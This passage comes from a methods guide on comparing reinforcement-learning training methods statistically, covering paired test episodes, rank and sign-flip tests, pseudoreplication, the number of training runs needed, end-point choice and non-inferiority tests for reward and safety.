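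Wu tested the differences without pairing, using the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, and reported a p-value of 0.34 for A2 against A8. The same test on the published returns gives 0.49. Wu acknowledges that four seeds are too few for statistical significance and recommends A7 for its consistency. The data give some support to the concern that A8 is riskier than A7, but not to the idea that it is riskier than A2. A8 beat A7 on three seeds but lost by 3.04 on seed 500, the hardest one, so an operator who will train only once and fears a bad outcome might reasonably prefer A7.

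Wu reports traffic delays only as means and standard deviations across the four seeds (711 ± 143 seconds for A2 and 602 ± 203 seconds for A8). Without the result for each seed, readers cannot calculate a paired interval for delay, the measure drivers would care about most.

Pairing also can't correct for how Wu scored the controllers. The returns come from training episodes, in which each run's traffic scenarios changed with its performance. Even with the same seeds, A8 and A2 may therefore have faced traffic of different difficulty in the 20 scored episodes, and A8's lead could partly reflect easier scenarios. To rule this out, Wu would have to test all the trained controllers on one fixed set of traffic scenarios.

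## Paired test episodes with fixed policies

Wu's traffic-light controllers were hard to compare because each one was scored in traffic that changed with its own training. Researchers can avoid this problem by finishing all the training first, then freezing the policies and running them through the same set of new episodes. For each episode, they subtract one policy's result from the other's. This method pairs finished policies, unlike sharing training seeds, which pairs training runs.

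### Setting up the shared episodes

Here are made-up platoon returns for two trained pairs of followers, A and B, on six shared drives. On each drive, both pairs follow a front car that behaves in the same way:

| Environment seed | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | −31 | −34 | 3 |
| 202 | −52 | −60 | 8 |
| 203 | −28 | −27 | −1 |
| 204 | −45 | −50 | 5 |
| 205 | −38 | −36 | −2 |
| 206 | −70 | −76 | 6 |

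Some drives are much harder than others, so the returns have a standard deviation of 16 for policy A and 18 for policy B. The differences between their returns on the same drive have a standard deviation of only 4, because drives that are hard for one policy are also hard for the other.

This works only if the environment seed depends on the episode's number and never on the method. *TANDEM*, which compares ways of training cooperative teams, spells out such a scheme. Each training episode runs 12 simulated worlds in parallel, and world $j$ of episode $e$ gets the seed

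$$301 + 12\,(e-1) + j$$

Every method therefore trains on the same 12,000 or so worlds in the same order. The researchers keep two other pools of seeds separate. They use the validation pool, which starts at seed 100, to tune each method's settings and track its progress. The test pool, seeds 201 to 300, supplies the 100 episodes behind every reported result. Without a separate validation pool, the researchers would have to tune on the test episodes, and the final scores would partly reflect settings that happen to suit those 100 worlds.

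*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses the same design with 100 test seeds numbered from 20,000,000 upwards.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

*TANDEM* uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide whether the paired differences could be due to chance. The test works on ranks, so it doesn't require the differences to follow a normal distribution:

1. Drop any differences that are exactly zero.
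2. Rank the rest by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and, separately, those of the negative ones.
4. Work out how often chance would produce sums at least this unequal if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

In the six drives above, the two negative differences are the smallest in size, so their ranks add up to 1 + 2 = 3. The positive ranks add up to 18. Six differences can have 64 combinations of signs, and 5 of these give a negative sum of 3 or less. Another 5 are equally extreme in the other direction, so the p-value is 10/64, or about 0.16. These six drives are too few to show that A is better.

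Ranks can understate rare, severe failures such as crashes. Suppose policy A keeps slightly shorter gaps than B and scores 0.5 higher on each of 99 drives, but crashes on the hundredth and scores 100 lower. A's average return is about 0.5 lower than B's. However, the crash counts only as the highest of 100 ranks, so the positive ranks add up to 4,950 and the only negative rank is 100. The test therefore strongly favours A, even though only A crashed.

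Researchers should therefore report the average difference with an interval, and count violations separately. *Auditability Is Not One Property* uses a *bootstrap* interval. It draws 100 episodes at random from the 100 test episodes, with repeats allowed, calculates their average difference, and does this 5,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those averages. It can still miss rare events, since a crash that occurred in one test episode is absent from about 37% of the draws, and no draw can include a crash that didn't occur in the test episodes.

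### One trained policy per method

In *TANDEM*, a team of agents trains with a critic, a network that sees the whole situation and estimates how well the team is doing. The agents lose the critic when deployed, so the method is meant to prepare them by training them, where possible, on what each agent can see for itself. The researchers compared it with six established methods on nine versions of three tasks: finding targets, sampling a field of unknown values and fighting wildfires. The tasks have no separate safety cost.

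Each method trained one policy per version, always with training seed 42. The significance tests include a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, a p-value has to be below about 0.008. These are five of the nine results:

| Task | TANDEM | Best of the other six | Methods that TANDEM significantly beats |
|---|---|---|---|
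| Targets, small map | 3.70 | 2.63 (MAPPO) | 6 |
| Targets, larger map | 6.91 | 5.48 (MAPPO) | 6 |
| Sampling, strong noise | 37.79 | 31.68 (MAPPO) | 6 |
| Wildfire, open | 290.1 | 284.5 (COMA) | 5 |
| Wildfire, more open | 306.6 | 315.3 (MAPPO) | 5 |

TANDEM had the highest average on eight of the nine versions, and no other method was significantly better on the ninth. In the abstract, the researchers call TANDEM "the best method" on eight of the nine, but they omit their condition that the results hold only for the shared training seed.

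The researchers' tests of altered versions of their own method show why the condition matters. On the larger target map, a version that trains only on the critic's full view scored 9.10, significantly more than TANDEM's 6.91. That gap of 2.19 is wider than TANDEM's lead of 1.43 over MAPPO, and the theory behind the method would suggest the opposite result. We can't tell whether the altered version is better on this map or seed 42 happened to favor it, because there is only one policy for each version.

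One method, MAVEN, scored exactly −60, the penalty when every fire burns out, on the more open wildfire task. It must have received this score in all 100 test episodes, so the standard error is zero, but that doesn't show whether another training run would have learned to put fires out. On the slightly easier wildfire task, MAVEN's single policy scored 40.

The researchers argue that a shared training seed favours no method. It does prevent them from picking a lucky seed for their own method, but one method can still be luckier than another with the same seed. TANDEM's and MAPPO's networks have different structures, so seed 42 gives them unrelated initial weights. Even identical initial weights may do little to equalise luck. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) compared pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and earliest experience but no other randomness. Across ten such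 pairs per task, the correlation between their scores fluctuated around zero.

The test episodes used little computing time. A training run takes 1.2 million steps, while 100 test episodes of 100 steps take 10,000, less than 1% of that. The number of methods and tasks therefore limited repeated training more than the range of worlds did, although the supplement describes the design as trading repeated training for a wider range of worlds within a fixed computing budget. The researchers trained 126 policies in total. Five seeds for each would have required 630, but five seeds on fewer tasks might have fitted the budget.

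### Language-model teams on 30 shared seeds

Some controllers need no training by the experimenter. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) put released language models in charge of four simulated defenders, which have 40 seconds to keep two or four intruders out of a protected region. The models choose tasks once per second, and conventional controllers handle the movement. The outcome is a breach if any intruder gets in and no breach otherwise.

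The study compares three kinds of team. In the commander team, one model assigns everyone's tasks. In the consensus team, each defender's model adjusts that defender's bids for tasks, and an auction gives each task to one defender. The independent team uses the same bids without the auction, so several defenders may chase the same intruder. Each team ran the same 30 seeds under every combination of two intruder counts and five network conditions, for a total of 900 episodes across the three teams.

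A seed fixes the starting positions, the messages that get lost and, in one condition, which defender sends false reports. Separate random streams control the lost messages and the choice of false reporter, so both are the same for all three teams. The episodes still diverge after the start because the language models' answers are partly random.

For each matched pair of episodes, Ullah and colleagues record +1 if only the first team suffered a breach, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. They then average these values within each seed. If one team had breaches in 3 of 8 episodes on a seed and the other in 1 of 8, that seed contributes (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. They calculate the interval from the 30 seed averages, using the Student's t multiplier for 29 degrees of freedom. Episodes on the same seed are not independent, because a starting position that suits the consensus team could affect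 all eight comparisons on that seed.

Over the four network conditions without false reports, the breach rate was 15% for the consensus team, 29% for the independent team and 32% for the commander team.

| Comparison | Difference in breach rate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commander − consensus | 17 | 9 to 24 |
| Consensus − independent | −14 | −22 to −6 |
| Commander − independent | 3 | −5 to 11 |

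Ullah and colleagues chose these three comparisons before running the episodes, so they couldn't pick the most favourable ones afterwards. The results are good evidence that the auction helps, particularly because the independent team is the same as the consensus team except that it has no auction.

Treating each team's 240 episodes as unrelated observations would have given almost the same interval for the commander and consensus teams, about 10 to 24. Perhaps the starting positions mattered little compared with the randomness in the models' answers, or perhaps the precision gained from pairing and the precision lost by grouping by seed canceled out. The experimenter can't know in advance whether the two methods will agree, so calculating over seeds is safer.

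The 30 seeds cover many starting positions but only one language model, the low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which fills the role that a trained policy has elsewhere. Even thousands more starting positions would not show how the results depend on the model. When Ullah and colleagues let Flash-Lite set the bid weights itself, the consensus team had breaches in 23 of 30 episodes with four intruders and an undisturbed network. With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the same role, the team had breaches in only 7 of 30.

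### Counting episodes as training runs

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a simulated network that delivers a million data packets in one run. The packets share one layout and one seed, so the run is one experimental unit with a million observations. Treating the packets as a million experiments is called *pseudoreplication*.

The same error is easy to make with trained policies. Suppose a laboratory trains methods A and B with the same three seeds and tests each pair of policies on the same 1,000 drives. Within each pair, the difference between the two policies' results on a single drive has a standard deviation of 15.

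| Training seed | Average of A − B over 1,000 drives | 95% interval for these two policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 to 10.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 to 4.9 |
| 3 | −2 | −2.9 to −1.1 |

A laboratory that used only seed 1 would report that A is significantly better, one that used only seed 3 would report that B is, and each would be right about its own policies.

If the laboratory pools all 3,000 differences, it gets an average of 4 and an interval from 3.4 to 4.6, which makes the evidence for method A look firmer than it is. This interval is about 26 times too narrow because pooling treats 3,000 drives as 3,000 training runs. The interval computed from the three training runs is −11 to 19. The laboratory has measured three pairs of policies very precisely, but their results range from −2 to 10, so a fourth pair could easily favour either method.

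More drives don't help because, as in the earlier formula for a single method's average, only the number of training seeds divides the between-run part of the variance. For $R$ training seeds with $m$ drives each, the variance of the estimated difference $\hat\Delta$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{R\,m}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the true average difference varies between pairs of policies, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ how much the difference varies between drives for a single pair. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* derives the same form for the average score of a single method. If all runs use the same $m$ test episodes, the formula also has a small term, divided only by $m$, for episodes that tend to favour one method in every run.

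With a between-run standard deviation of 6 and a within-run standard deviation of 15, as in the example, the formula gives:

| Training seeds | Drives per seed | Between-run part | Within-run part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 12 | 0.75 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12 | 0.075 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 12 | 0.000075 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 250 | 3 | 0.075 | 1.8 |
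| 30 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.075 | 1.1 |

The third row and the last two rows all use 3,000 drives. With three seeds, the standard error can't fall below 3.46, no matter how many drives the laboratory adds.

Between-run variance matters more on some tasks than on others. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* measured between-run and within-run variance for one algorithm on five simulated control tasks, with ten training runs and ten test episodes per run. On a walking task, the between-run variance was about 80,000 and the within-run variance about 1,900, so increasing the test episodes per run from 10 to 100 would reduce the standard error by only 0.1%. On a reaching task, where the within-run variance was five times the between-run variance, the same increase would reduce the standard error by 16%. Doubling the number of training runs would reduce it by 29% on either task.

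Zheng and colleagues tested cooperative safety with package-pushing robots, running all six trained policies for each method from the same 500 starting situations. With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's safe success rate had a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points across training runs. Chance in 500 episodes would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.1 points, which accounts for 5% of the variance, so nearly all of the spread reflects real differences between the six policies.

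### Analysing several runs on shared episodes

The simplest correct analysis reduces each training run to one number before calculating anything else. *PAVE* (2026), a study of robot control, tests policies on matched starting positions. One set of its experiments uses three training seeds with 100 trials each, and the paper states a sample size of three, not 300. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise averages the episodes within each of ten runs, and states that successive saved versions of a policy from one run don't count as separate runs. When the methods also share training seeds, the researcher can subtract these averages seed by seed, as in the paired analysis of training runs.

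A *hierarchical bootstrap* uses individual episodes but accounts for how they are grouped. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses one to compare two ways of training language-model agents, with three training seeds each. Each of 10,000 rounds draws three seeds at random, with repeats allowed, then draws test items within each of those seeds. The intervals exclude zero on all three of the paper's benchmarks. The paper cautions that with only three seeds, the intervals are approximate.

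This caution is probably too mild. A bootstrap only resamples the existing runs, so its interval hardly extends beyond the best and worst of them. In the platoon example, it would run from about −2 to 10, less than half the width of the interval based on Student's t. If all three seeds favour A by more than the episode noise, a bootstrap interval will almost always exclude zero. But even if the methods were equally good, all three seeds would favour the same method one time in four.

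*Why2Speak* (2026) compares reward designs for policies that can decline to act. It concludes that when each method is trained only once, no analysis of the test items can make up for the lack of repeated runs, because the differences between runs could be larger than the apparent differences between the designs.

### Choosing which policy to deploy

When an operator must choose between two trained controllers to install, the formula has no between-run term, and the variance of the difference is $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/m$. With a within-run standard deviation of 15, a thousand shared drives give a standard error of 0.47. Shared test episodes are the right design for this decision, and one policy per method is enough.

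The best policy to install may not come from the best training method. Someone installing one of the teams trained in *TANDEM* on the larger target map should prefer the altered version that scored 9.10, whether or not that version would win again after retraining. *What Broke & Why* makes the related point that one training seed can be enough for a bounded measurement, such as how fast a program runs, but not to establish a gain of two percentage points from training or to show that a method is stable across runs.

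The test drives must resemble the traffic the controller will work in, and the followers must be tested with the partners they will have on the road. The operator also needs new test drives after choosing among many candidates. Suppose ten policies are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2.3 too high on average. A second set of drives that wasn't used to choose the winner gives an unbiased estimate of its performance.

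Detecting a difference in rare violations takes far more episodes than detecting a difference in reward. If policy A alone crashes on two of 1,000 shared drives and policy B alone crashes on six, only those eight drives distinguish the two policies on safety. Equally safe policies would produce a split at least this uneven 29% of the time, so even 1,000 drives don't show which policy is safer.

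## How many training runs are enough

The number of training runs needed to compare two methods depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect, how much results vary between runs, and how often the experimenter is willing to reach a wrong conclusion.

A *false positive* occurs when a test finds a difference between two equally good methods. The *false positive rate* is how often this happens when the methods are equal. Most researchers accept a rate of 5%, so they call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A test can also miss a difference that exists. *Power* is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. If a study has low power, its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that the methods are equal.

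### Calculating the number

Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference worth detecting. To count as significant at the 5% level, the average difference must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, so $\delta$ must equal about 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of runs gives

$$n_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2} + 1.9 \qquad\qquad n_{\text{unpaired}} \approx \frac{7.85\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{\delta^2} + 1.0$$

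where $n_{\text{paired}}$ is the number of pairs, $n_{\text{unpaired}}$ is the number of runs per method, and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The factor 7.85 is the square of 2.80, before rounding. The small terms at the end allow for the fact that the experimenter has to estimate the standard deviations.

In Wu's traffic-light experiment, the paired differences between A8 and A2 had a standard deviation of 2.18, and the two methods' own standard deviations were 4.73 and 3.07. With these values, and rounding up, the formulas give:

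| True difference to detect | Pairs | Runs per method without pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 251 |
| 2 | 12 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 29 |

Detecting a difference of 2 therefore takes 24 training runs with pairing and 128 without. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

Wu's four pairs had only about a 25% chance of detecting a true difference of 2. With a standard deviation of 2.18, four pairs reach significance only if the average difference is above about 3.5, so a significant result would have overstated a true difference of 2 by at least three quarters.

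These numbers are imprecise because a standard deviation estimated from four differences is very uncertain. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 1.2 to 8.1, so detecting a difference of 2 could take from 6 to about 130 pairs. Removing seed 400 alone lowers the standard deviation to 0.18 and the calculated number of pairs to three.

The experimenter should base $\delta$ on what improvement would matter in practice, not on the difference observed in a small study. That difference is uncertain, and it may be too large because researchers are more likely to follow up on results that happened to come out large.

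More training runs sometimes take little computing time. In the car platoon experiment, which used three seeds, one run took about three quarters of an hour, so twelve pairs of runs comparing contracts with ordinary shields would have taken about 18 hours. Nobody has published the standard deviation of those paired differences, so twelve pairs might not be enough, but they would at least give a usable estimate of it.

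### What tests do with few runs

Much of the current advice on the number of seeds goes back to two papers by Cédric Colas, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. The earlier one, *How Many Random Seeds?*, gives another example of two groups of runs of the same algorithm that seem to differ significantly, this time on a simulated running robot with five seeds per group (p = 0.031).

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how often such errors occur. They drew thousands of small samples from known distributions and applied six statistical tests to each. The table below shows the power of Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different standard deviations, for unpaired, normally distributed runs. The columns give the true difference between the methods' means, measured in standard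 deviations.

| Runs per method | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 | Difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |

With three runs per method, the test misses even a difference of two standard deviations most of the time. Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 runs per method to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, about 20 for one standard deviation, and 5 to 10 for two. The figure of 100 is higher than necessary because they tested 50 and 100 runs but nothing in between, and the formula gives 64.

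They also compared two real algorithms, SAC and TD3, with 192 training runs each on the running robot. The average difference was 0.93 standard deviations, and they suggest 10 to 15 runs per method to detect it. This seems optimistic, since ten runs detect a slightly larger difference only 55% of the time in their own table, and the formula gives 20 runs per method.

Small samples can also produce too many false positives. The bootstrap did so in every condition with about 40 runs or fewer, and Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50. Welch's test was among the most reliable, but its false positive rate rose to about 10% when one method's results were skewed, even with large samples. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend using Welch's test with a stricter threshold, such as 0.01. In the traffic-light example, detecting a difference of 2 with the stricter threshold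 takes 18 pairs instead of 12.

Experimenters often plan a study by estimating the standard deviation from a small pilot. *How Many Random Seeds?* shows how a low estimate can lead to too few runs. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 and a pilot of five runs gives an estimate of 0.6, a large but realistic error. The experimenter would then plan 7 runs per method to detect a difference of 0.9, when 17 are necessary. Seven runs would detect it slightly less than half the time. The paper recommends pilots of at least 20 runs, which is more than the main study needs in this example. It also assumes a test for a difference in one direction only, and a test for either direction would need 21 runs instead of 17.

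### A floor under the p-value

The sample-size formulas assume that results are roughly normal, but a *sign-flip test* doesn't. If two methods are equally good, and chance is as likely to favour one as the other by any given amount, each paired difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test counts how many of all the possible sign combinations give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

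With $n$ pairs there are $2^n$ combinations. Even if every seed favours the same method, at least two combinations are as extreme as the result, namely the real one and its mirror image. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore $2/2^n$:

| Pairs | Combinations of signs | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
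| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |

With five pairs or fewer, this test can't reach significance at the 5% level, however large the differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test has the same limit. With six pairs, the result can be significant only if all six favour the same method. In the traffic-light example with a true difference of 2, that would happen about 31% of the time. Making six comparisons with a Bonferroni correction requires at least eight pairs per comparison.

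The t-test has no such minimum p-value. In the earlier made-up platoon example, where method A beat method B by 4, 3 and 5 on three seeds, the sign-flip test gives p = 0.25 and the paired t-test gives p = 0.02. The t-test gives a much lower p-value because three differences this close together and this far from zero would be rare under a normal distribution centred on zero.

But training results often fall into clumps, as DQN's returns did on the hill-climbing car. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but each paired difference is close to either +4 or −4, with equal probability. With three seeds, all three differences have the same sign a quarter of the time, and the t-test is then almost always significant. Its false positive rate is therefore close to 25%, not 5%. Three seeds are also too few to tell whether the differences are clumped.

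Tests for unpaired runs also limit how small a p-value can be. With three runs per method, the six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.1. In Colas and colleagues' simulations, the Mann–Whitney test therefore never found a significant difference with three runs per method, even when the methods differed by two standard deviations. Their permutation test, which reassigns the results to the two methods at random, should not have found any either, but it did in 12% of simulations with a true difference of half a standard deviation. The program probably does not count reassignments that tie with the real result, which would make its p-values too small. Their advice never to use permutation tests with fewer than ten runs may therefore not apply to a correctly computed exact test.

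A floor on the p-value also makes it impossible to establish that a method is harmful. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with PPO-Lagrangian and added a bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description such as safe driving. On the easiest of three driving tasks, with three seeds per method, the bonus raised the share of episodes with a very high collision cost from 14.0% to 32.7%. Results got worse on all three seeds. A bootstrap interval for the change excludes zero, but as Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge, the change could not have reached significance in an exact test on the seeds. The lack of significance in such a test is therefore not evidence that the bonus is harmless.

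### When three runs look better than twenty

The simulations by Colas and colleagues cover only reward. For methods with a safety cost, the best evidence on sample size comes from CRAX, where Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks. They expressed the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, and averaged it over methods and over reward and cost.

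| Training runs | Half-width in theory, in standard deviations | Half-width in CRAX, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | about 90% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.7 | about 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest |
| 20 | 0.5 | still about 30% on the hardest |

The middle column is calculated from Student's t distribution. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that using more than five seeds brings little benefit on most tasks, although they use ten. Five may be enough if one method scores twice as high as the other. But an interval of plus or minus 22% is too wide to distinguish two methods that differ by 10%. In theory, going from five runs to twenty would shrink the interval by more than half.

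On two tasks, one with a robot arm and one in which a robot pushes a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and later runs differed from them. For normally distributed results, this should happen to a single method on a single measure only about 4% of the time. That it happened on two of eight tasks, even after averaging over methods, suggests that the results were not normal. Tomilin and colleagues report that on the hardest tasks a robot occasionally fails to learn anything useful. If one run in ten fails like this, three runs will include no failure 73% of the time, and their interval will not reflect the risk of failure. Twenty runs will include no failure only 12% of the time.

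Even ten seeds can leave the size of an effect unclear. On the hardest driving task, Tetteh and Fleming used ten seeds per method, and the CLIP bonus lowered the share of very costly episodes from 31.6% to 19.4%. Nine of the ten seeds improved. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven only 2% of the time, so the bonus probably helped. But when they trained the same method again with the same settings, the share changed by 8.2 percentage points, and by 11.5 points on the four seeds used in both sets of runs. They therefore trust the direction of the 12.2-point improvement more than its size.

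More seeds also can't correct for poor settings; they only give a more precise estimate of how each method performs with those settings. In CRAX's block-pushing task, changing one setting of the underlying PPO algorithm raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader, FOCOPS.

### Choosing the end point

The *end point* is the number that represents each training run in the comparison. It could be the score at the end of training, an average over the last part of training, or the score of the saved policy on separate test episodes. Different end points can lead to opposite conclusions.

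Tetteh and Fleming's third environment is a simulated race track with 200 road barriers. Training lasts 50 epochs of 20,000 steps, and the safety limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. One run takes about 20 hours, which helps explain why most comparisons have only three seeds. The average cost of plain PPO-Lagrangian and of one version with the CLIP bonus depends on the end point as follows:

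| End point | Plain PPO-Lagrangian (2 runs) | With CLIP bonus (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training epoch | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Average of the last ten epochs | 41.4 | 22.5 |
| 50 test episodes per saved policy | 10.7 | 22.1 |

The two methods are about equally safe in the final epoch. Over the last ten epochs, plain PPO-Lagrangian's average cost is far over the limit and nearly twice the other method's, but in the test episodes its cost is less than half the other method's. Two runs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the cars barely moved, so a low cost on this track doesn't indicate good driving.

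The same thing happens when the seeds match. Tetteh and Fleming compared two versions of the bonus on three shared seeds. These are the differences in cost, with negative numbers favouring the newer version:

| Seed | Final epoch | Last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | −5.4 | −5.5 |
| 123 | −7.8 | −15.8 |
| 456 | −2.4 | +4.3 |
| Mean | −5.2 | −5.7 |
| p-value, paired t-test | 0.08 | 0.43 |

The average barely changes, but the p-value is more than five times higher for the last ten epochs because the three differences are further apart. In the same study's comparison of training with and without a filter on the bonus, the last ten epochs gave the lower p-value (0.10 against 0.30, one-sided). Neither end point is consistently more favourable, so a researcher who looks at both can usually pick one that makes the new method look better.

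Choosing the end point before training removes this freedom. If the claim is about the policies a method produces, the natural choice is to test the saved final policy on separate episodes. Colas and colleagues also recommend separate test episodes, because scores collected during training are harder to interpret.

If the claim concerns a whole stretch of the learning curve, the rule for declaring a winner also has to be fixed in advance. Colas and colleagues give the example of testing the last 100 points and declaring a winner if more than 50 tests are significant. If the methods are equal and each test has a false positive rate of $\alpha$, an average of $100\alpha$ tests will be significant by chance. The probability that at least 50 tests are significant can't be more than $100\alpha/50 = 2\alpha$, since otherwise the average would be higher than $100\alpha$. Using $\alpha = 0.025$ for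 each test therefore keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5%, even though neighbouring points on the curve are strongly related.

The plan should also cover broken runs. One of the race-track runs stopped early and saved only its untrained starting policy. Including that policy would have raised the method's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1. Tetteh and Fleming reasonably excluded it and explained why. But a researcher who decides such cases after seeing the results can change an average substantially.

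### When to stop adding runs

Suppose a laboratory trains six pairs, gets p = 0.08, and trains a few more to see whether the result becomes significant. Each additional test gives it another chance of a false positive. If it tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs and stops at the first significant result, it will find a difference between two equally good methods about 14% of the time. With ten batches, the rate is about 19%.

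The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. A laboratory that wants the option of stopping early can plan its looks at the data beforehand and divide the 5% significance level between them. With two looks, each test would use a threshold of 0.025, and a sign-flip test would need at least seven pairs at the first look to reach it. A pilot counts as a look if the laboratory includes its runs in the final analysis and would have given up after a disappointing result.

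Another option is to keep adding runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough, regardless of which method is ahead. This doesn't favour either method, but it tends to stop when the runs so far happen to agree. On CRAX's robot-arm and block-pushing tasks, such a rule could have stopped after three runs, with an interval narrower than the one from twenty runs. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of runs. Even a minimum of ten may be too few, because if one training run in ten fails, ten runs will include no failures about a third of the time.

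## Testing reward and safety together for dominance

A claim that one safety method dominates another is about both reward and safety, so it needs more than a significance test on each. Researchers first have to decide what "dominates" means, how much loss they will tolerate on either outcome, and how to handle violations too rare to appear in the data.

### What "dominates" can mean

Let $\Delta_R$ be method A's average reward minus method B's, and let $\Delta_C$ be the same difference in average cost. A dominates B *on average* if $\Delta_R \ge 0$ and $\Delta_C \le 0$, and at least one difference is not zero.

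Averages can hide bad runs. A stricter requirement is *first-order stochastic dominance*, which compares whole distributions. Let $F_A(x)$ be the probability that a training run of method A produces a return of $x$ or less. A dominates B in reward if

$$F_A(x) \le F_B(x) \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad F_A(x) < F_B(x) \ \text{ for at least one } x$$

A is then at least as likely as B to achieve any return an operator demands. Anyone who prefers more return to less should choose A, however cautious they are. For cost, the inequalities are reversed because less is better.

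The third meaning is that A beats B *on every shared seed*. If that were true of all possible seeds, A would also dominate in distribution and on average, but the reverse doesn't follow. Suppose method A returns −30, −40 and −50 on three equally likely seeds, and compare it with three rivals:

| Rival's returns on the same seeds | A better on average? | A better in distribution? | A better on every seed? |
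|---|---|---|---|
| −34, −43, −55 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −55, −35, −45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −42, −42, −42 | Yes | No | No |

The rival in the second row beats A on two of the three seeds, but A's best, middle and worst runs are each better than the rival's corresponding run. In the last row, A has the higher average, but only A returns less than −45, so an operator who fears a bad run might prefer the rival.

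Small samples often produce these patterns by chance. If methods A and B are equally good and each has $n$ independent runs, sorted from best to worst, A leads at every rank with probability $1/(n+1)$. This probability is 25% with three runs and 5% with 19. Dominance on average is the easiest version to test with ten or twenty runs, but it should come with a plot of the individual runs.

When these definitions treat reward and safety separately, they do not account for how the two combine within an episode. The transport task with three obstacles showed that a method can lead on each outcome but achieve both in the same episode less often than another method. Where an operator needs both, safe success should be measured as a separate outcome.

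### "No significant difference" is not "no worse"

Papers often report that a new method is significantly safer and that its reward is "not significantly different". A study can easily get the second result by training very few policies, because a study with low statistical power misses most real differences.

A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the new method. The experimenter fixes a margin $m_R$, the largest loss of reward that still counts as "no worse", and a margin $m_C$ for extra cost. The null hypotheses $H_0$ say that A is worse by at least the margin:

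$$H_0^R:\ \Delta_R \le -m_R \qquad\qquad H_0^C:\ \Delta_C \ge m_C$$

A passes on reward if the lower end of the confidence interval for $\Delta_R$ is above $-m_R$, and on cost if the upper end of the interval for $\Delta_C$ is below $m_C$. A *superiority test* works the same way with a margin of zero. With a reward margin of 2, significance and non-inferiority can come apart in both directions:

| 95% interval for A − B in reward | Significant difference? | A no worse, with a margin of 2? |
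|---|---|---|
| −1.2 to 1.6 | No | Yes |
| −6 to 5 | No | Not shown |
| −1.6 to −0.3 | Yes, A is worse | Yes |
| −6 to −3 | Yes, A is worse | No |

Small studies usually give the result in the second row. It means that the study can't rule out a large loss, but it doesn't show that A is worse.

*Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of language-model agents that must follow a policy, reports such a result. It set a non-inferiority margin of 0.10 on reward in advance and compared agents in six variants of the experiment, each on the same 15 tasks. The average difference over all 90 paired runs was 0.000. But four of the six variants failed the non-inferiority test because their intervals were wider than the margin, which the paper calls a lack of power and not evidence of harm. Two variants of one configuration had opposite differences, −0.133 and +0.133.

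The 90 runs are also not independent. Resampling whole tasks gave an interval of −0.089 to 0.100 for the average. The lower end is just inside the margin, but the paper treats the question as unresolved and estimates that answering it would take 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

### Defending a margin

The test's conclusion depends on the margin, so readers should check how it was chosen. With a margin of 10, almost any platoon controller would count as "no worse". The experimenter has to set the margin before seeing the results and should be able to justify it in terms of the task, for instance as the extra gap between vehicles that a road operator would accept in exchange for fewer crashes.

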